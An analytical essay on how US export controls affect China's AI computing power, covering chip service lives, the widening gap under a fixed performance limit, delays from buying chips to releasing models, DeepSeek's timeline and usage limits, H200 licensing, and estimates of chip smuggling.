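| Restriction | Last chips bought before it | Retirement after 3 to 4 years | Retirement after 6 to 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100 | 2025–26 | 2028–30 |
| October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 2026–27 | 2029–31 |
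| April 2025 | H20 | 2028–29 | 2031–33 |

Epoch AI considers a typical chip life of three to six years likely, but the evidence on service life favors six to eight. If the shorter estimate is right, China will have lost most of the A100s it bought before the first ban by December 2026, and its H800s will be nearing the end of their lives. If the longer one is right, even the A100s bought just before that ban will have at least two more years of use after that date. Delivery and installation add a few months to every date. The H20 dates are the least certain because the US government allowed licensed sales again within months of banning them.

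These retirements will hurt the companies that own the chips, but whether China loses its H800s in 2027 or 2030 will barely change the comparison with the United States. Epoch estimates that all the A800s and H800s Nvidia sold amount to about 155,000 H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped about 13 times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, when it delivered about 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU, the AI chip it helps Google produce.

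*How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, July 2025) concluded that the chip controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models, though it said the gap in access to chips might grow over the next year or two. At that time, the H800s were less than three years old, and the restriction on the H20 had lasted three months. Even if chips lasted only three years, hardly any of those China had bought since the first ban would have gone out of service, so it was too early to look for a shrinking stock.

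Twenty-one months after the ban on the H800, it was not too early to look for a relative decline. If the controls had stopped the inflow of chips completely in October 2023, American companies would by then have been many times better supplied than Chinese ones. Chinese models still scored about as well, so either the inflow had held up or model quality did not depend closely on a country's total compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had argued for the second explanation two months earlier. A country short of chips can still gather enough for one flagship model, and the shortage first limits how many companies can compete and how widely they can offer their models. RAND expected the controls to "bite harder" later, as training runs required larger clusters.

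### A fixed limit and faster chips

Most of the controls block only chips above a performance limit, and such a limit becomes stricter over time even if BIS doesn't change it. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-center chips in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, which is growth of about 1.6-fold a year. While the limit stays fixed, the best chip a Chinese company can buy falls further behind the best chip an American company can buy.

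When BIS set its limits in October 2023, Nvidia's best chip, the H100, had 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. By 2025 Nvidia's best chip was the B300, which had 23.6 times the H20's TPP, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. The ratio had more than tripled even though BIS had not lowered the TPP limit.

Allowing sales of the H200 reduced the gap to 3.54 times. If Nvidia's chips keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years and the H200 remains the best chip that Chinese companies may buy, the gap will return to 23.6 times in about four years, around 2029.

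Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate the same 3.54-fold gap for the original rule of October 2022, because the H800 had the H100's full processing power. Their comparison includes only chips that Nvidia made. The 2022 rule set no ceiling on processing power for chips with slow connections, so Nvidia could presumably have later sold a Blackwell chip with slower connections in China. The limit on processing power that tightens over time dates from 2023.

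The ban also tightens much faster for arithmetic than for memory, because memory speed doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. The B300 reads its memory at 8 terabytes per second, only twice as fast as the H20, so the H20 has fallen behind far less for inference than for training.

Buyers can partly make up for slower chips by buying more of them. At list prices, the B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. These gaps are much smaller than the gaps in TPP per chip. But RAND estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs, which would use more electricity and make it harder to divide the work among the chips.

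In the same model, a performance limit alone works more slowly than a total ban. If world inflows grow 2.5-fold a year and chips get 1.6 times faster each year, the number of chips bought must grow about 1.5-fold a year. Suppose a country can buy as many chips as it likes, and increases its purchases at that rate, but can never buy a chip faster than today's. If it starts level with its rival and chips last four years, then after three years it has about five times its original computing power, and its rival has three times as much as it does. That gap is far smaller than the 25-fold gap under a total ban at the same growth rate, but it keeps widening as long as the limit stays unchanged.

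Permission to sell a chip also doesn't mean that many are delivered. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). On November 17 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The 3.54-fold gap therefore reflects what the rules permitted for most of 2026, but very few Chinese buyers benefited from it.

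### What the model leaves out

Some chips fail early and others run for a decade, so a real stock would decline gradually instead of dropping suddenly from 1.00 to 0 as in the example. A ban also lengthens the service life L, because owners who cannot buy replacements keep their old chips, which further delays the absolute decline. The longer life does little to slow the relative decline, since keeping an old chip in use adds no new computing power.

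The example also assumes that nobody stockpiles chips before the ban. A country that doubled its stock beforehand would double its own capacity until the chips wore out. But even a stockpile that large would delay its decline relative to its rival only modestly, by the time the rival's stock takes to double. That is seven months if the rival's stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and nine months if it keeps growing 2.5-fold.

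China's installed stock also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which count toward another country's stock. A ban on renting can cut off access to these chips at once, whereas purchased chips can stay in use after a sales ban until the end of their service life.

The model treats the two countries' inflows of chips as independent, but they are not when factories are at full capacity. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for other customers, because both chips need the same type of memory. A B200 is about 2.5 times as powerful as an H200, so the United States could lose more computing power from such a sale than China gains. A ban would then widen the gap by increasing the United States' computing power as well as reducing China's. This estimate assumes that memory makers cannot expand production, which becomes less realistic over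 several years.

Measuring everything by arithmetic speed is another simplification. In November 2026 Jason Li of Epoch AI reported that ordinary computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over one year, while capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, had grown 4.6-fold. If the newest chips are so much better at running agents, a country without them falls behind in this work faster than a count of H100-equivalents suggests.

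Finally, some installed chips may be idle. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been unused in 2025, many of them in badly run data centers. That figure may well be too high. If 80 percent were right, Chinese companies could in principle do five times as much computation without adding any chips, and a ban on new ones would take correspondingly longer to hurt them.

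## From installed chips to trained models and wide use

A company that buys AI chips has to wait for delivery, install them in a data center and network them before it can use them. Researchers then need months to develop a new model, and firms and the public take longer to use it widely. A drop in chip purchases therefore affects new models a year or more later, and the economy later than that.

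One estimate, from a 2025 comment on the blog post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, is that it takes 6 to 12 months to procure and install the chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them. The commenter is almost certainly Erich Grunewald, whom the post credits with the points about export controls that changed its conclusions. The two ranges add up to 12 to 30 months, which the commenter rounded to one or two years. By this estimate, the chip rule that took effect in November 2023 would have begun to affect Chinese models between November 2024 and May 2026.

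### Delivery and installation

Actual waits for chips vary more than Grunewald's first range allows. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Maybank analyst who puts DeepSeek's wait for the latest Chinese chips at more than a year. Permission can take just as long. President Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025, but eleven months later Beijing was still refusing to let about 600,000 of them in from Hong Kong. Buyers also need financing. In November 2026, bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that was to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

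Companies that rent chips skip this stage. If the new remote-access rule cuts them off when its grace period ends on February 17, 2027, the effect on new models would appear between August 2027 and August 2028, based on Grunewald's second range. It would appear earlier where the cutoff interrupts work already under way.

Installation delays also help explain why so many of China's AI chips appear to be idle. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the share working at any moment at only about 20 percent, with a range of 10 to 30 percent. This is a guess based largely on conversations. The other chips are in transit, newly installed, between training runs or in reserve. When purchases grow quickly, delays alone can leave a large share of chips idle. If the total number of chips a country has bought grows 2.5-fold a year and each chip takes six months to start work, 37 percent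 of them are not yet running. With a delay of twelve months, the share is 60 percent.

### Experiments, training and release

Before a large training run, researchers test changes to the model's design, data and settings on a small scale and drop most of them. ChinaTalk assumes that such research in China uses about 50 million chip-hours a year, about 18 times what DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model. A chip-hour here is one H100, or its equivalent, running for one hour.

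The main training run can be short. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which is about 58 days on 2,000 chips or 12 days on 10,000. ChinaTalk assumes that China's training clusters train models for only about four months a year and are idle or run inference the rest of the time.

Further training turns the raw model into a useful product. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts many problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. This work can continue after release. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, released its Hy4 model in early November 2026. On November 21, its developers said Hy4 still had a lot of room for improvement, especially at this stage, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026).

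The table gives a rough length for each stage. The ranges for delivery and installation, and for developing a model as a whole, come from Grunewald's estimate. The others are approximate judgments based on the cases in this section, since companies seldom publish the dates.

| Stage | Rough length | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery and installation | 6–12 months | Over a year for scarce or unapproved chips; almost none for rented ones |
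| Research experiments | 3–12 months | Researchers can start on older chips |
| Main training run | Two weeks to four months | More chips shorten it |
| Further training | One to six months | It can continue after release |
| Testing and release | Days to three months | A shortage of chips for serving users can delay a launch |
| Wide use by the public | Weeks to two years | A free app spreads fastest |
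| Heavy use by firms | One year to several | Firms have to reorganize their work |

The stages overlap, so adding up their lengths overstates the total delay. A company with an older cluster can finish its experiments while it waits for new chips. If it already has a good model, it can use new chips for inference as soon as they are running. A ban can therefore limit the supply of AI services within 6 to 12 months, well before it affects new models.

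Two cases suggest that Grunewald's range for developing a model is about right. DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 and V3 in December, seven months later. The American move to Blackwells also took at least six months. xAI had some by June 2025, but most new frontier models that December were still trained on Hoppers.

### DeepSeek from 2022 to 2025

DeepSeek is the best-known test of the controls, and its timeline shows why the delays matter. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the company's chips to its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s, then Nvidia's best chip, and spent about $180 million on two data centers. Only four other Chinese companies had that many A100s. This was legal because the first controls came in October 2022.

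High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in 2023 and could also legally buy H800s until October of that year. According to CSIS, officials had realized by December 2022 that such chips defeated the purpose of the first rule. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which it reported training on H800s. On January 20, 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before it answers. A week later Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed.

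V3 came out 14 months after the H800 ban and 26 months after the first chip rule, so DeepSeek took between 14 and 26 months to get from buying the chips to releasing the model. That is consistent with Grunewald's 12 to 30 months. R1 is therefore weak evidence about the 2023 rule. Even at Grunewald's fastest pace, a company that had planned to order chips the day that rule took effect would not have released its model until November 2024. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that if the government had banned the H800 sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train on the much weaker H20. R1 is much better evidence about the 2022 rule, which left a chip on sale that was good enough to train it.

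This assumes that DeepSeek was telling the truth about its chips. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, reported that it had 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and at least 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell in China. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s, and the company would have good reason to hide that. CSIS finds strong evidence that DeepSeek used H800s for V3, because many of the model's technical improvements get around that chip's slow connections. But if DeepSeek relied heavily on H100s for R1, the model is evidence of weak enforcement rather than a delayed effect. R1 may also have benefited from H20s that DeepSeek bought after the 2023 rule. Those chips were legal throughout 2024 and suited to generating the large amounts of text that reinforcement learning needs.

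Critics argue that the delay doesn't matter because Chinese companies responded to the chip shortage by learning to need less compute. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the analyst Brendan Burke, who credits Chinese labs with making one of the most compute-intensive calculations in a language model about ten times simpler. Burke thinks they found the method because they had too few chips for the more wasteful one. If he is right, the method will remain useful after the old chips are gone.

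RAND replies that all AI companies look for such savings, and that a shortage also reduces the number of experiments they can run. It adds that if less compute led to better research, poorly equipped startups would lead the field. This refutes the claim that scarcity helps overall, but Burke's narrower claim about one technique could still be true. Even if it is, better-supplied American companies can copy the technique once it is published and run it on far more chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raises a different objection, that chip controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. That is surely right, but the 2023 rule needed only to slow that development.

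By Grunewald's longest estimate, the 2023 rule should have affected Chinese models by May 2026, so its defenders can no longer use the delay to explain a lack of effect. Chinese models released since then are a fair test of the rule as it worked in practice, including the H20 sales, overseas rentals and smuggling that continued while it was in force.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost $5.576 million, which made the controls look even weaker because almost any large company could afford that. It calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, so the figure covers the use of the chips during V3's training but not the purchase of a cluster. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on AI servers alone, about 290 times as much.

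The figure also leaves out salaries, earlier experiments, failed attempts and the later training that turned V3 into R1. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted by CSIS, considers the cost of a final run a useful measure of efficiency but a very poor guide to what a model really costs. ChinaTalk raises the reported chip-hours by half. It suspects Chinese labs of understating their compute to look efficient and avoid scrutiny, but it offers no direct evidence that DeepSeek did so.

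In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports the agencies' claim that the $5.6 million also excludes the cost of data obtained this way. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

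To train V3, DeepSeek needed a large cluster of connected chips for weeks, and enough other chips to find out beforehand which methods worked. For judging export controls, this matters more than the price of the run, because a competitor with $5.6 million but no access to such a cluster could not have trained V3.

### Serving users

A company can gather its best chips for one training run and use them for something else afterward, but it needs chips to serve its users every day. ChinaTalk estimates that China's AI services keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. At that rate, they use as many chip-hours every 12 hours as V3's entire reported training run.

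The world's use of AI, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), has also grown about fivefold a year, according to ChinaTalk. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said efficiency in training and inference was doubling every year. At that rate, a company would still need 2.5 times as many chips each year to keep up with fivefold growth. A company that cannot get them has to raise prices, limit use or postpone new products. Its best model can still improve, because the company can give training priority over other uses of its chips.

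DeepSeek's users ran into such limits in November 2026. On November 16, many reported new restrictions on the free app and website, and DeepSeek's on-screen notices gave insufficient compute as the reason, according to Yicai's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026). DeepSeek cut the maximum input to about 40,000 characters and blocked users from continuing some long conversations after a few days of inactivity. Some users reached their daily limit in less than two hours. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026) describes these as the first limits on free users' overall usage since the company's founding, although DeepSeek had restricted rapid repeated requests and some file uploads in May.

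The limits came two months after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, weekly use of V4.1 Flash rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in the week before the limits. DeepSeek's services had also partly failed at least five times since the start of October, including a five-hour outage on October 15. Developers who pay for access kept their separate limits. Free users had no paid plan to switch to on the app or website, so part of this shortage comes from DeepSeek's decision not to charge them, which could leave a popular service short of chips in any country.

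The evidence from prices is more mixed. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that black-market prices for racks of B300s had surged to $2.8 million, which may reflect tighter enforcement as well as stronger demand. Huang (2026) cites in *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* an analysis in which restricted chip access is the most critical cost burden for Chinese AI. Yet Chinese models remain cheap to use. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models do reasonably well on about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American models. A shortage may therefore raise chip prices and lead to usage limits while the listed price of using a model stays low.

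### What Chinese companies have said about shortages

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that compute was still the biggest problem in AI. Yicai reported Liang as saying that the team knew how to train its models but lacked the computing resources. DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time, which gave Liang a reason to emphasize a shortage that money could fix. But RAND had quoted Liang in February 2025, long before DeepSeek had outside investors to persuade, as naming "the embargo on high-end chips" as the main constraint. That makes the 2026 statement more credible.

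Tang Daosheng, the head of Tencent's cloud business, wrote in an internal magazine in August 2026 that a severe shortage of compute had slowed both model training and products. Zheng (2026), in *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑*, reports that Tang was responding to criticism that Tencent had been slow in AI, which gave him a more obvious motive to blame the shortage. Tang also mentioned that Tencent had rebuilt its Hunyuan model several times, which must have taken time as well.

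The new US rule on remote access led to further warnings. On November 18, 2026, the day before it took effect, Lau told investors that Tencent's next model might take longer to release. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data center expansion. Both were predictions, made before the rule could have delayed anything. Tencent also had another reason to lower expectations, since its quarterly investment had risen more than sixfold in a year while its operating profit had fallen 6 percent. Three days after Lau's warning, Tencent's developers still planned a much bigger model.

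Companies have reasons to play down shortages too. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Lau also said Chinese chips can fully support inference because Tencent's models are so efficient. Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026) adds that Tencent had seen no harm to its cloud business so far. Tencent does not want to alarm its cloud customers, and the Chinese government urges companies to use domestic chips.

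A company's actions are better evidence than its statements, especially when those actions lose it customers. After Zhipu AI released its GLM 4.7 model in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it had to cap daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20 percent of their earlier level. The case appears in a 2026 essay published by the Asia Society that favors strict controls, but Zhipu had little to gain by turning customers away. The cap shows that Zhipu was short of compute, but not how much of the shortage came from export controls, since fast-growing demand also pushed up chip rents in the United States in 2026.

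These accounts disagree about what a chip shortage will limit first. The Asia Society essay predicts that it will limit how many people Chinese companies can serve around the world, whereas Tencent expects delays in training. ChinaTalk also considers training the tighter constraint, because it requires China's best chips. Both views can be true, depending on the company. A company that loses rented Blackwells may have to delay its next model even though it has plenty of weaker chips for its users, while a company whose users multiply in two months may run short of every kind of chip. Startups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax are in the weakest position because, as Kok and colleagues note, they may have to rent from the large Chinese companies they compete with.

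### Adoption as a separate delay

People can start using a new model almost at once. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States a week after the release of R1. By December 2025, 602 million people in China had used generative AI at least once, according to official figures cited by ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk estimates that 175 to 240 million people use it regularly, and that some 300 million casual users together need only about 1,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of the computing power China uses for inference.

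Firms use far more compute once they build AI into their daily work, and that takes longer. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms use AI through direct connections to their software about 40 percent as much as American firms do. This is a rough guess, since companies in both countries disclose little about it. ChinaTalk attributes the gap to less automation and shallower use of AI in Chinese business software, so more chips alone would not close it.

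Tencent's plans illustrate the time scale. Its AI assistant for the messaging app WeChat had 30 million daily users in November 2026, out of 1.4 billion people on the app, and Lau asked for about 18 months to make it far more capable. Tencent says that even serving all of them would be cheap, because the assistant runs on a small specialized model. The company does not expect its heavy spending on data centers in 2026 and 2027 to improve its finances markedly until 2028.

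The economic effects of a chip ban therefore trail its effects on models, and slow adoption can hide a shortage for years. While firms use little AI, a modest stock of chips is enough for them. Once they run many AI agents, the same stock may fall far short. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that the country that uses AI best will gain the most, whoever makes or owns the chips. A commenter who works on chip export policy replied that adoption is hard to separate from access to chips, because with ten times as much compute, the United States could run ten times as many agents as China even if their models were equally good. This reply is persuasive once agents are in wide use, but less so while firms are still learning what to do with them.

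Military effects are even harder to date. An army has to test a model, fit it into its equipment and train people to rely on it, and it does most of this in secret. ChinaTalk estimates that surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems together account for 45,000 H100-equivalents, but this is the figure it is least confident about.

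## How China kept getting foreign computing power

China has never faced a total ban like the one in the worked example. Since 2022, Chinese companies have stockpiled chips before new rules took effect, bought weaker chips that the rules allowed, bought smuggled chips, and rented chips in other countries. A stockpile delays the effect of a ban only once. Weaker and smuggled chips continue to add computing power, but the weaker ones perform worse and the smuggled ones cost more. Renting lets a company use the same chips it is forbidden to buy.

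### Purchases ahead of a rule

Stockpiling is hard to measure because sales figures don't record why customers bought. The best numbers are for the H20. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban in April 2025. Epoch's sales database lists 144,000 of these for 2024, which leaves about 76,000 for the first three and a half months of 2025. That is about 22,000 a month, compared with an average of 12,000 a month in 2024.

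The increase may have been stockpiling by buyers who expected a ban, but sales may already have been rising during 2024, and the success of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 gave Chinese companies another reason to want chips for inference. Even if the whole increase was stockpiling, it came to about 34,000 H100-equivalents, or three months of purchases at the 2024 rate.

The US government limited the rush to buy Nvidia's H20 chips by restricting their sale without public notice, which left Nvidia expecting charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and supply commitments. With a few months' warning, Chinese companies could have bought many of those chips. But many of the firms that rushed to buy in 2023 left much of their equipment underused, so a stockpile does not always delay a ban's effect.

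### Weaker chips that complied with the rules

The A800 and H800 delayed the first rule's effect on training by about a year. After the second rule, buyers had to accept the H20's slow arithmetic, but China imported about 1.5 million H20s before the US banned them. Together, these have the memory bandwidth of about 1.75 million H100s.

When the United States banned H20 sales to China in April 2025, smugglers filled part of the gap. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that sellers in China moved more than $1 billion of smuggled chips between April and July. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, more than half of them Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. Together they had the computing power of about 44,000 H100s, compared with 36,000 for an average quarter of H20 sales in 2024. Some of the smuggled chips would have arrived without the ban, but demand for them seemed to fall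 when the United States lifted it in July. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling picked up again.

Nvidia's newest chip for this market is the RTX PRO 5500, a graphics card for powerful desktop computers. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each, and that all Chinese orders together exceeded six million. The orders probably exaggerate demand, because buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need. Nvidia might make no more than three million cards for the whole world in 2027, and one source expected buyers to get 5 to 10 percent of what they had ordered, or 300,000 to 600,000 cards on six million orders. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive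 $70 billion GPU order* put the share at 1 percent, or about 60,000 cards. Under either estimate, these cards added little to China's computing power in 2026.

### Licensed H200s and Beijing's import limits

The H200 was by far the most powerful chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China in 2026. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the US think tank IAPS, estimated that the cap in the January rule would allow sales of about 890,000 chips. IAPS calculated that selling that many would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected level for 2026. It also estimated that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s.

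Deliveries were much smaller. The first licensed shipments went out in the quarter to July 26 and made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-center revenue, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the next quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales over the two quarters totaled at most $3.3 billion.

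Beijing was a large part of the reason few H200s reached the mainland, because it approved imports case by case. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites a July report that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong.

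The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. If Nvidia had received $3.3 billion for that many chips, each would have cost $5,500, less than half the price of the far weaker H20. The price was more plausibly between the H20's $12,000 and the roughly $38,000 per chip that H200 servers sold for on China's unofficial market in autumn 2025. At those prices, $3.3 billion would buy between 87,000 and 275,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the revenue for all the chips in Hong Kong, or the sources may have overstated their number.

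A blocked shipment adds nothing to China's stock of chips, whether Beijing or Washington blocked it. So if Chinese AI slows in 2027 for lack of H200s, American controls will be only part of the explanation.

### Epoch AI's estimate of diversion

Any total for diverted chips is an estimate because smugglers don't report their sales. In an April 2026 estimate, Epoch AI measured the same flow both as chips left legal supply chains and as sellers offered them inside China.

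For the first count, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine tenths of that computing power. Epoch AI then lowered the total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. It assumed that the reports were about 80 percent accurate, that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro shipments reached China, and that between none and all of the chips missing at Megaspeed did. It also raised the total to allow for undetected smuggling.

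The estimate of how many chips were smuggled depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists are assumed to have detected. In a simplified calculation, the midpoints for the two big cases and 80 percent accuracy give about 150,000 H100-equivalents that arrived. If that was 80 percent of all smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. If it was a quarter, the total is about 600,000, and if it was a tenth, 1.5 million. Epoch AI's own simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain number, gave nearly the same range, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million and a median of about 530,000.

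It is also the assumption with the least evidence. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its report gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote.

Epoch AI made its count inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores, that claimed to sell banned chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit during the H20 ban. It then added about a fifth for chips that companies smuggle in for themselves. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

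Epoch AI averaged the random results of the two counts, giving more weight to the one based on indictments and investigations. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total compute at the time.

Averaging the two counts narrows the interval because they are seldom both unusually high. The narrower interval is justified only if their errors are unrelated. Both counts used some of the same press reports, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

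### Other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had estimated smuggling in 2024, and ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares them with its own, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses:

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | |
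| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total for computing power is almost 50 percent higher than ChinaTalk's, mainly because it assumes that smugglers carried newer chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times report both describe a large trade in B200s, a type of Blackwell, which favors Epoch AI's assumption. The estimates agree on the number of chips, but they are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method and several of its numbers for the count inside China.

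In November 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting chips Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts and a B300 server about 15, so 1.5 gigawatts could run 1.2 million H100s or 800,000 B300s, the equivalent of 1.2 to 2 million H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted the figure to "up to 1.5 million" chips, which allows only one kilowatt for each chip and its share of the server.

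The SemiAnalysis figure covers most of an additional year, so it does not contradict Epoch AI's. If smuggling continued at the pace Epoch AI estimated for 2025, the total would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. But the 1.5 gigawatt figure comes from a database that SemiAnalysis sells, and outsiders cannot check the calculation.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites public trade statistics as support. Chinese customs reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it ships the product first, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The gap shows that many servers reach China through other countries, but the customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell.

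Nanos and colleagues infer from the prices that many of these servers contain AI chips. Units that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary servers, and the average jumped in 2026. They estimate the value visible in 2026 trade statistics at $11 billion or more. The inference is reasonable, and importers have little reason to disguise banned chips inside China, where selling them is legal. But an average price doesn't show which chips a server contains or how many. A server full of H200s, which a few companies could import legally in 2026, would also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

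SemiAnalysis also finds that more chips leave the factories than appear in data centers outside China. Some of the difference must be chips in transit or awaiting installation.

### Supermicro, Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips. The indictment specifies that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and says that the intermediary company diverted "most" of what it ordered. If the charges are true, this scheme moved as much computing power in two years as Nvidia's H20 sales supplied in 2024.

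Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's data centers. Investigators suspect that some of the other 50,000 went to China, but nobody has shown publicly where they are. In the podcast *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), the journalist Jing Yang discusses a $7.5 billion gap in chips that points to intermediaries besides Megaspeed.

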